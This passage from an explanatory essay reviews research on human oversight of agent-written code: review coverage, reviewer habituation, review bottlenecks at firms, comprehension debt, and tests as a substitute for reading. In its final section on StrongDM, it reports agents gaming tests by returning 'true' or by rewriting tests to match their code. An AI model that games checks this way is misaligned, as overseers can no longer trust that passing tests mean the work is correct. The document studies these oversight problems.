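Readers should also look for errors on their own before they compare notes. In Myers's experiment, the most effective methods used pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Panko's groups never found new errors by meeting, so he questions whether the meeting is necessary. Combining three separate lists of errors would give almost the same result.

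### What everyday code review finds

Reviewing a pull request is usually much less demanding than a formal inspection. One or two colleagues look at the lines that changed, and they don't have to write down what each part does. They also spend much of their effort on things other than faults. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that programmers and managers at Microsoft most often gave finding defects as the reason for review. But in the review comments they sampled, suggestions for improving the code were about twice as common as comments about defects.

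Changes made after a review follow the same pattern. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes to code under review in two projects. About three quarters made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation, and about a quarter corrected what the program did.

These proportions describe what reviewers asked for. They aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained. Reviewers may have missed many functional errors, or the programmers may have removed most of them by testing before review. The maintenance work is useful, but a long list of review comments is poor evidence that the reviewer would have noticed a wrong refund rule.

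Experiments on security flaws come closer to measuring what reviewers miss. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None found all the vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them.

Many reviewers miss a security flaw even after a warning. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people code that failed to check its input properly, a common weakness that can let an attacker feed harmful instructions to a program. Some found the flaw only after the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability, and 60 people (41%) still couldn't find it.

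Instructions can make a large difference, however. In an experiment with 150 participants, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. This suggests that some reviewers who could recognise a flaw don't look for it unless asked. A company that wants a reviewer to check the refund rule should probably say so in the request.

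### Whether errors are harder to find in code

Experiments don't clearly show that people find a much smaller share of the errors in code than in spreadsheets. Panko's 2016 figures are 60% for spreadsheets and 20% to 40% for code, but in 2008 he described the two detection rates as very similar. Anderson's participants found only 37% of the errors in a spreadsheet, while Basili and Selby's professionals found about 61% of the faults in code without comments. None of these experiments gave the same people the same calculation in both forms, which would be the proper test.

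There is no good evidence that moving a calculation from a spreadsheet to code makes its errors harder to find for someone who can read both. How hard the error is to spot and how carefully the person reads seem to matter more than the notation.

Moving from spreadsheets to code changes who can check the work, since a finance manager may not be able to read the code. That matters if knowing the subject helps more in finding errors than knowing the tool, and there is a little evidence that it does. In a 1993 experiment that Panko describes, qualified accountants found slightly more spreadsheet errors than business students did, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones.

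The amount of code is a bigger problem. Each engineer on OpenAI's team was responsible for 2,000 or more new lines a day, which would take at least 20 hours to inspect at 100 lines an hour. Even then, a single reader would probably miss a large share of the errors.

But companies seldom inspect their spreadsheets this carefully either. Aurigemma and Panko report that error rates in working spreadsheets are almost as high as in newly built ones, which suggests that people correct few errors after a spreadsheet is built. By Panko's figures, software starts with a similar error rate, 2% to 5% of lines, and repeated testing and inspection reduce it to between 0.1% and 0.3%. If nobody went through the formulas in the company's revenue spreadsheet, replacing it with a pipeline removes little checking, and the company could end up with fewer errors if it tests the new code properly.

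## What happens to code review when agents write the code

Detection rates measure what people find in the changes they read. When agents write the code, there are many more changes to review, so oversight also depends on how many of them people read and whether reviewers stay careful as more arrive.

### How many agent-written changes people review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular open-source GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

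People don't seem to be especially careless with agents' work. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects, the difference almost disappeared. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written changes and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones. Agent-written changes were slightly more likely to get some kind of review, from a person or an AI (71% against 65%).

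The two results differ because the comparison includes only projects for which the dataset also had human-written changes. Subtracting the agent-written changes in those projects from the total leaves about 24,000 in other projects, and people took part in reviewing only about 10% of these. The low overall figure may therefore be due more to the projects than to who wrote the code. For example, if one person runs a project and gives tasks to an agent, there may be nobody else to review the changes.

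In both results, silence also counts as a lack of review. Duma and colleagues would count a change as unreviewed if someone read all of it and merged it without writing anything. But someone who writes "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as a participant even if they read nothing, so the true share of changes that people read could be higher or lower than 16%. Silence could distort the comparison too. If people are more likely to comment when a colleague will read the comment, the figures may understate how many of the agents' changes they read.

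Using the same dataset, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that projects merged 28.3% of agent-written pull requests within a minute. The median change in this group was 68 lines, which nobody can inspect in a minute. By the paper's figures, about 98% of these instant merges came from OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 43% of Codex's pull requests within a minute, but only 1% of those from Devin, another coding agent. A difference this large probably comes from how people use the two agents. Codex users may have read the changes before opening the pull requests, which GitHub would not record, or nobody may have read them at all.

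More recent data suggest that unreviewed merges are becoming rarer. Agarwal and colleagues tracked a different set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at 14%. These figures cover only merged changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 61%.

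However, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. The developer can reasonably count as a reviewer because they didn't write the code and may notice things an author would overlook. But if they described the refund rule wrongly to the agent, they are unlikely to notice the mistake in code that follows their description.

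### What people write in those reviews

People's comments on agents' work are often instructions. In the projects with both human and agent authors, Duma and colleagues classified about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes as commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting problem. The share was under 2% on human-written changes. Most of the other comments were ordinary review, a category that includes short remarks like "done" and "thanks". People left about 43 ordinary review comments for every 100 agent-written changes and 74 for every 100 human-written ones.

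The classification doesn't separate instructions that come from careful reading of the code from those given without opening it. Someone who tells an agent to include refunds on earlier months' sales has noticed that the code leaves them out, but someone can tell an agent to fix a failing test without looking at the code.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed agent-written code, their conversations had 11.8% more rounds of comments than when they reviewed human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that agents' code had more problems, or that agents needed more explanation before fixing problems.

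This finding has less support than the total suggests, because only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing agent-written code. In 154,469 others, an AI reviewer commented on code that a person had written. The data also can't show how many agent-written changes passed without any conversation.

Zhong and colleagues also found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked why the code worked as it did, discussed tests and explained the project's conventions. Such comments may spread less knowledge when an agent wrote the code, because no colleague learns from the explanation unless someone else reads it or writes it down.

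### Whether reviewers are more careful with AI-written code

Reviewers say that they demand more from AI-written changes. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones. Their other answers also differed:

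| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves despite a remaining doubt, and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Blocks the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pauses the review if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

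It makes sense to rely less on tests if the agent wrote those too. An agent that misunderstands the refund rule can write a test that expects the wrong total, and its incorrect code will pass. But reasoning through every critical case takes much longer than checking that the tests passed, so reviewers are taking on more work per change just as the number of changes grows. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second paper on the same survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, reports that 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

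In the second paper, 195 reviewers gave a usable answer about how their communication had changed. Of these, 60% wanted more proof that a code change worked, such as logs, edge cases or evidence that someone had run it. About 38% had to reconstruct the purpose of the change or supply missing context, and 29% wanted a person to take responsibility for it. More than a quarter described their reviews as blunter or less like mentoring. One respondent said that human authors need empathy and explanations to learn, whereas reviews of AI-written code are "purely transactional".

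These are answers to a questionnaire, and people may not review the way they say they do. An eye-tracking experiment comes closer to showing what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, an AI tool the researchers had invented. People had written all of the code, and each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference in how participants read a passage came from the label.

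Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-written. On one difficult 25-line passage, they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%, but on very short passages the label made no meaningful difference. The label also didn't change how far their eyes jumped between resting points, where short jumps suggest detailed, line-by-line reading. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on code they thought was AI-written but didn't read it more thoroughly, even though many said in interviews that they had.

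That conclusion depends on treating the length of a jump as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who goes over a passage twice has arguably read it more thoroughly than someone who goes over it once in jumps of the same length. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more faults. They also planted faults in their own files but chose not to assess how many each participant found, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the extra time helped.

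The interviews show that people used the time differently. Participants who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for untidy code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some treated the prompt as a specification and repeatedly checked the code against it. This suggests that a company could help reviewers with little effort by keeping the prompt with the change. A reviewer who sees "subtract this month's refunds" next to the code can check whether the code does that.

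Knowing that AI wrote the code doesn't always change a reviewer's decision. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the author as human or AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Whether approval becomes a habit

Someone who has approved fifty good changes from an agent may look less closely at the next one. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of this in about seven months of GitHub data from 2025, covering 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that the approval rate rose from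 30.1% to 36.8%.

The difference is larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments they left on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The typical delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This is probably due to longer queues, since the delay includes all the time before the reviewer began reading.

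Yu and colleagues tested other explanations. The changes didn't get smaller, so later ones were not obviously easier to review. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Among people who had reviewed changes from several agents, approvals rose by about nine percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, so an improvement in one agent can't explain the whole trend.

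The agents may all have improved during the period. The companies behind the main ones updated them, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They argue that habit fits the evidence better than well-founded trust, because people with good reason to trust an agent would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely. They take the fall in comments as a sign of less inspection, but better code also gives a careful reader less to comment on. A stronger test would plant known faults in agent-written changes from time to time and record whether experienced reviewers find fewer of them.

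Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges became rarer, and they present this as the opposite of the finding above. The two findings could both be true, because a project can start reviewing every change while each reviewer looks less closely. The blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected contain many complaints about less careful review. One writer says that engineers who review 200 AI-written pull requests in a few weeks are "skimming, not reading". Others say that tidy, conventional code makes them less suspicious, although some react to AI by reading every line. These accounts explain how a habit of skimming might form, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

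Yu and colleagues suggest that teams rotate reviewers, give a second look to changes from anyone with a long run of approvals, and show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed. They didn't test these measures. A long run of approvals could also come from a careful reviewer whose agent does good work, so the second look would have to include inspecting the code.

### Whether review limits how much software companies produce

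Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where reviewers are often volunteers. Companies can assign people to review and can see whether a review queue is delaying their products. One participant in the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it.

Economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton measured the effect across hundreds of companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, including code changes, calendar events and entries in Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and bugs. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. This accounts for trends that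 affected every firm, but not for all the other changes a firm may have made when it adopted the tools.

Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the November version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. The number of Jira issues resolved, which is closer to a count of finished work, rose by only 13.7%, and Chen and Stratton call that result borderline.

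Meanwhile, the time from opening a pull request to approving it rose by 56.1%, as changes waited longer for a reviewer and reviews took longer once they began. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%.

They conclude that review has become a bottleneck, which would explain the longer waits and the shift of labour into review. The bottleneck may not explain the whole gap between code written and work finished, since agents might also write more lines for the same task or split it into more pull requests.

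These companies seem to have responded to agents by reviewing more, which is evidence against a general shift to rubber-stamping. Woodruff, a software writer, had claimed that most teams approve AI-written changes without reading them properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. Reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly. If each developer produced 44% more code with the same number of reported bugs, there were about 30% fewer reported bugs per line.

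That is limited evidence. The count includes only bugs that someone has noticed and reported, and others will appear later. Woodruff points out that companies that pay to monitor their engineering may also be better organised than most. The paper has no data on outages, but one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that AI-written changes had caused at the engineer's company. That company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code.

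Hiring more reviewers would not quickly remove the bottleneck, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews and new employees need time to learn it. AI reviewers hadn't removed it either. About 79% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Chen and Stratton also used a model to project the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how much a company might hope to gain from faster review. Woodruff worries about how companies will pursue that gain. A team can shorten its approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by reading less of them, and approval times alone don't show which it did.

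### How long it would take to read everything

The amount of code to review can grow quickly. OpenAI's million-line codebase took five months, during which the team grew from three people to seven. A full-time engineer works roughly 870 hours in that time.

At Panko's inspection rate of 100 lines an hour, a million lines would take 10,000 hours. Khojah and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines, or about 460 lines an hour. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,170 hours.

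| Reading rate | Share of three engineers' working time | Share of seven engineers' working time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour | 385% | 165% |
| 460 lines an hour | 84% | 36% |

At the slower rate, seven engineers couldn't have inspected all the code even if they did nothing else. They might have managed it at the faster rate by working on it all day, but nobody can inspect code for that long. If all seven had been there from the start and inspected code for two hours every working day, they would have covered about 700,000 lines at the faster rate or 150,000 at the slower one.

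How much this matters depends on how many errors the unread code contains. A simple expression gives the number that escape review:

escaped errors = V × d × (1 − s × p)

Here V is the number of lines, d is the average number of errors per line, s is the share of lines that people review, and p is the share of errors they catch in those lines. The total number of errors is V × d, and reviewers find a share s × p of them.

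Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month with two errors per 100 lines, the low end of Panko's range for new code. Each month's code contains 200 errors. If people review half of the lines and find 60% of the errors in them, they find 60 errors and miss 140.

Now suppose the team adopts agents and its output rises by 44%, as it did at Chen and Stratton's firms, but people still read 5,000 lines a month. The code now contains 288 errors. People find the same 60, so 228 escape, an increase of 63%. To bring the number of escaped errors back down to 140, they would have to read about 12,300 lines a month, roughly two and a half times as many. Even if they read every line, 115 errors would escape.

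Because the expression multiplies s by p, halving the detection rate is as harmful as halving the amount of code that people review. If reviewers start approving changes out of habit and p falls from 60% to 30%, the team finds 30 errors instead of 60 in the 5,000 lines it reads. The project's history would still show the same number of reviewed changes.

The right value of d for agent-written code is uncertain. CodeRabbit, which makes an AI code reviewer, has reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human-written ones. But it benefits if companies believe that AI-written code needs more review, and some of those issues may be matters of style that no user would notice. Independent evidence is mixed. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which is consistent with lower quality before review. The number of bug reports stayed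 steady, which suggests that most of the extra problems didn't reach users or haven't been reported yet.

The expression also assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. A team that knows which changes are risky can do better by reading those first. Dao and colleagues built a model that ranks agent-written pull requests as soon as they arrive, mainly by their size and the kinds of file they touch. Reading only the top 20% would cover 69% of the pull requests that go on to need the most review. But the model predicts how many reviews and comments a change will receive, and a one-line mistake in the refund rule might receive none.

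## Whether people still understand software they did not write

Some of the errors that escape review eventually cause a failure that someone has to deal with. Suppose the pipeline reports $403,000 for March, but the bank deposits suggest a figure nearer $380,000. Someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the refund rule, the exchange rates or the sales data, and then change the code without breaking anything else. Someone also has to decide whether to stop the pipeline in the meantime, which requires knowing what else uses its output.

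*Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes a gap between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain. The gap may cause no trouble for years, until the system fails and nobody available can work out how to repair it. The paper draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that programmers have a "theory" of their program that lets them explain, change and diagnose it. In Naur's view, the program's text doesn't contain this theory, so a company can lose the understanding even if it keeps all its code.

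### What comprehension debt is

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to change or repair it. Storey (2026) calls it cognitive debt in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* and gives an example from a university entrepreneurship course. Student teams were building software quickly with AI, and by the eighth week one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

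Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts that make code harder to change later. Storey separates this from the team's lack of understanding, because a team can have either problem alone. An agent might write a tidy, well-tested pipeline that nobody in the company can explain, while an engineer who has maintained a messy program for ten years may know where to find the refund rule. Storey also uses the term intent debt for missing records of what the software is for and why people built it as they did.

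Comprehension debt also differs from a loss of individual skill. An excellent programmer who joined the company yesterday knows nothing about its pipeline. A training course would not help with that, but a week spent studying the pipeline would.

How much a team needs to understand depends on what it may have to do. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources such as blog posts and online discussions, points out that gaps in one person's knowledge need not matter if a colleague can fill them. If the company could recalculate March revenue by hand in an afternoon, it could manage with a fairly poor understanding of the pipeline.

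Nobody has a standard way to measure the debt in a working team. Storey suggests looking for signs of it, such as a change with results its author didn't expect, or a system that only one person understands. Researchers have mostly tested individuals on small programs.

### How well people know code they generated

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig compared people's understanding of code they had written, code they had generated with AI, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each completed one small Java task by hand and another with an AI chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so that an easy task wouldn't favour one condition. They didn't tell participants about the comprehension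 test beforehand, in case people studied the code more than usual.

Once a participant's code had passed the researchers' tests, an experimenter planted four faults in it, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The unseen program had five. Participants then searched all three programs for faults:

| | Self-written | AI-generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
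| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People found 11% more faults in their own code than in code they had generated, and took 20% less time. The estimates in the last row adjust for differences in the tasks, their order and the participants' experience. On that measure, people were about 22% faster with their own code (p = 0.043; a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if there were no real difference). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 38%, so the true advantage could be negligible or substantial. The evidence that people knew generated code better than unseen code is much stronger, as they needed about half as long per fault in the generated code (p < 0.001).

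Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in generated ones. They took the test in the same session, and they might remember much less after six months.

For a task this size, the time lost was also small compared with the time saved. Programming took about 25 minutes by hand and 15 minutes with AI, while searching for faults took only 30 seconds longer in generated code than in people's own. But people missed 20% of the faults in generated code and 11.5% in their own, and a missed fault in a working program could take up far more time than the ten minutes saved.

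Each task involved writing a single method, which is a short, named piece of a program. A person can read one from scratch in a few minutes, so the experiment can't show how well people understand a program with a million lines. The AI was also weak. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own equipment with its reasoning mode switched off. On one of the three tasks, it failed all ten trial attempts when given only the task description. Participants therefore had to correct its work, and probably learned something by doing so. An agent that gets everything right the first time gives people less reason to look at the code. However, Oertel and colleagues suggest that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

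Participants also knew less about generated code when they had done less of the work. Those who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's lines tended to take longer to find each fault. An engineer who describes a task to an agent and lets it merge the result, as OpenAI's team could, does even less of the work. That engineer's knowledge of the code may be closer to that of participants who had never seen the code than to that of participants who had generated it with AI.

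Someone who inherits a colleague's program also starts with code they haven't seen, but the colleague normally understood it at first and could answer questions. When an agent writes the code and nobody studies it, there may never have been anyone who understood it.

### What other experiments found

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents instead of a chat model. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap researchers conventionally call large.

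The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Both groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out: the agent's users understood less but started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the starting code's quality, the agent's users did worse. Good code can apparently make up for some lack of understanding, at least when the change is small.

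The way students accepted the agent's edits may also affect how well they understood the code. Seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. The first group had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment, so they may have understood more because they already knew more.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without using AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about debugging, possibly because people without AI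 had run into more errors and had to solve them.

The AI group's scores varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the group's members into six patterns of use. Twelve people asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with their code, and the average scores for their patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. The other 12 mostly had the AI write or debug the code, and the averages for their patterns were below 40%. Each pattern covers only two to seven people. They also chose how to work, so curious people may have asked more questions and learned more.

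Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension between those who had AI and those who didn't. But participants who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the work or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Tavantzis and colleagues cite the same experiment to support concerns about comprehension debt. Qiao and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved the performance of 15 people working on an existing codebase, but not their comprehension. Experiments this small could easily miss a difference as modest as the one Oertel and colleagues found between self-written and generated code.

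The experiments measured different things, so their results don't combine into a single estimate. The most consistent pattern is that people who delegate nearly everything understand the least, while those who question the AI or work through its code lose much less understanding. This pattern comes mostly from comparing people who chose how to use AI, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

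Written conventions may be another way for developers to keep some understanding of code that agents write. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small application with their usual AI tools. Midway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find the code at all. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were as fast as those who had written the code, because their teams' written conventions had made the agent arrange it in a familiar way. Seniority didn't predict who succeeded. With only 14 participants the evidence is tentative, but it fits the argument that structure can help both agents and people.

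### Making people explain code before they use it

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a more direct remedy. He or she divided 78 novice programmers into three equal groups and gave them up to 90 minutes to build a web application for students to choose courses. One group worked by hand, another used AI freely, and the third could use AI-generated code only after explaining it.

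When someone in the last group tried to insert generated code, a box appeared where they had to explain the code's logic and how it handled changes of state. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. They could insert the code only once they scored at least 3, which required explaining cause and effect. People needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most of the rejected explanations repeated names from the code or the AI's wording.

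All three groups then lost access to AI and had 30 minutes to fix a bug that the experimenter had added. The application showed a course as booked without waiting for the server to save it, so the course could vanish when the student refreshed the page.

| Group | Average building time | Failed to fix the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Worked by hand | 88 min | 31% |
| Used AI freely | 48 min | 77% |
| Explained AI code first | 65 min | 39% |

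The requirement to explain added about 16 minutes and roughly halved the failure rate. The two AI groups' applications worked about equally well before the bug, so nobody could have predicted the difference by testing them.

The question in the box may explain part of the benefit. It was always about changes of state, and the bug was a fault in how the application changed its state, so people in that group had practised explaining what later broke. A bug in the search function, for example, would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the whole program. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that simply slowing people down may have accounted for some of the effect.

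Six of the 26 people who used AI freely fixed the bug. They had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed.

A company could similarly require the developer who started the agent to explain the refund rule before anyone merges the change. This requirement might help experienced developers less, since they may already understand much of what they read. A busy developer could also easily evade it by having another agent write the explanation.

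### Whether agents can supply the missing understanding

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt that they matter much. Storey acknowledges that developers have always used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied solutions from the web, and that large systems never depended on one person knowing everything. AI mainly makes the gap in understanding grow faster and harder to notice. If a team can now ask an agent to explain or repair any part of its code, perhaps its members need to understand less of the code themselves.

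Some people who build coding agents think people still understand software they did not write. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of these builders and surveyed another 80. One interviewee recalled that programmers once distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but later mostly stopped writing machine code. The interviewee expected the same to happen with AI.

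The comparison is imperfect, because those programmers could still read the source code. A request to an agent leaves many decisions open, so someone who understands the request may still not know what the program does. Libraries are a closer match, because people rely on them without reading them. But a library usually has maintainers who understand and can fix it, while the company may be solely responsible for its agent-written pipeline.

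Several interviewees had already stopped trying to keep up. One described weekly changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines that nobody could read. Another said that when a bug appears in code people don't understand, they have an AI analyse and fix it, then run regression tests to check that what used to work still does. Lyu and colleagues say that this works around comprehension debt without reducing it.

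Bypassing the debt would be reasonable if the repairs were reliable. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the practice as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices Lyu and colleagues asked about. These ratings are the opinions of people who build agents and may be more optimistic than most, and nobody counted how many repairs worked. One interviewee warned that developers who keep going without understanding the code will suffer later, when they need to restructure it and have "no way to begin".

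An agent's chances of repairing software probably depend on how it failed. If the pipeline crashes, the agent can reproduce the crash, change the code and confirm that the crash is gone, much as Codex did with its bug videos at OpenAI. If the code overstates March revenue by leaving out refunds on February's sales, nothing crashes. The regression tests may pass both before and after a mistaken repair, because nobody wrote a test for those refunds.

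The agent could read the code and correctly report that it subtracts only refunds on the current month's sales. But it couldn't tell whether the company had chosen that rule or another agent had guessed it, unless someone had written the decision down. Storey warns that reasons are hard, and sometimes impossible, to recover later.

An agent's explanations can still help people learn, as they seem to have helped the novices who asked for them. But Storey advises teams against having AI write documentation that nobody learns from, because it makes the gap in understanding harder to detect. A team that asks the agent nothing until a failure occurs has to learn under pressure. If it suspects that the agent caused the failure, it has to judge the agent's account with little knowledge of its own.

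The experiments don't show how much this matters at work, because they tested people without a capable agent. Balepur and colleagues left students with the limited chatbot. Shen and Tamkin allowed no AI in the final test, and neither did Sankaranarayanan. People at work usually still have their agent when something breaks. A better experiment would have only one of two teams study a system, then give both teams the same agent when that system fails. Researchers could then compare how often each team found the real cause and how soon each decided to stop the system.

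One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees proposes that teams give up on understanding the code and instead preserve the specification, tests and surrounding infrastructure, so that an agent can generate a new program when the old one becomes a problem. About 67% of survey respondents rated this as effective. People would still need to understand the specification well enough to notice omissions, such as a missing rule for refunds on earlier sales. Each new version of the program might handle those refunds differently, and the company would depend on its tests to reveal the change.

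## Tests, scenarios and AI reviewers in place of human reading

A company can use tests to check what a program does without anyone reading its code. A test for the revenue pipeline might supply one sale of $500 and one refund of $80, then check that the result is $420. The test works just as well if the code is a million lines long or written in a language that nobody at the company knows.

The test also passes if the program returns $420 for every input, because it covers only one combination of inputs. It checks only the value specified in the test, so the same run could write a duplicate row to the database or copy customers' card numbers into the log, and nobody would find out unless another test checked for that.

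Somebody also has to know that $420 is right. Testers call the source of the correct answer an oracle. A person or agent who misunderstands the refund rule when writing the code will probably repeat the mistake in the test. A colleague who writes the test separately may understand the rule differently, and then the test fails and the two have to settle what the rule means. AI models may differ less than people do in how they understand a rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues in which the errors in AI-written tests clustered tightly and resembled those of the models that wrote the code, while human programmers' errors varied widely.

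An agent that can edit the tests can pass them even more easily by changing them. The software company StrongDM ran into this problem soon after it let agents write all the code.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems, so a fault could let in the wrong person. In July 2025 its technology chief, Justin McCarthy, started a team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, to find out how far they could get without writing code by hand. The following February, McCarthy (2026) described the result, which the team calls a software factory, in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The team's first rule forbids people to write any of the code, and its second is "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

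The agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that just returned "true". McCarthy also points out that when tests are in the codebase, an agent can rewrite them to match whatever the code does.

The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from beginning to end. For example, a new employee might ask for access to the budget folder and should get access to that folder and nothing else. The team often stored scenarios outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data to check that a model hasn't just memorised its training examples. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective.

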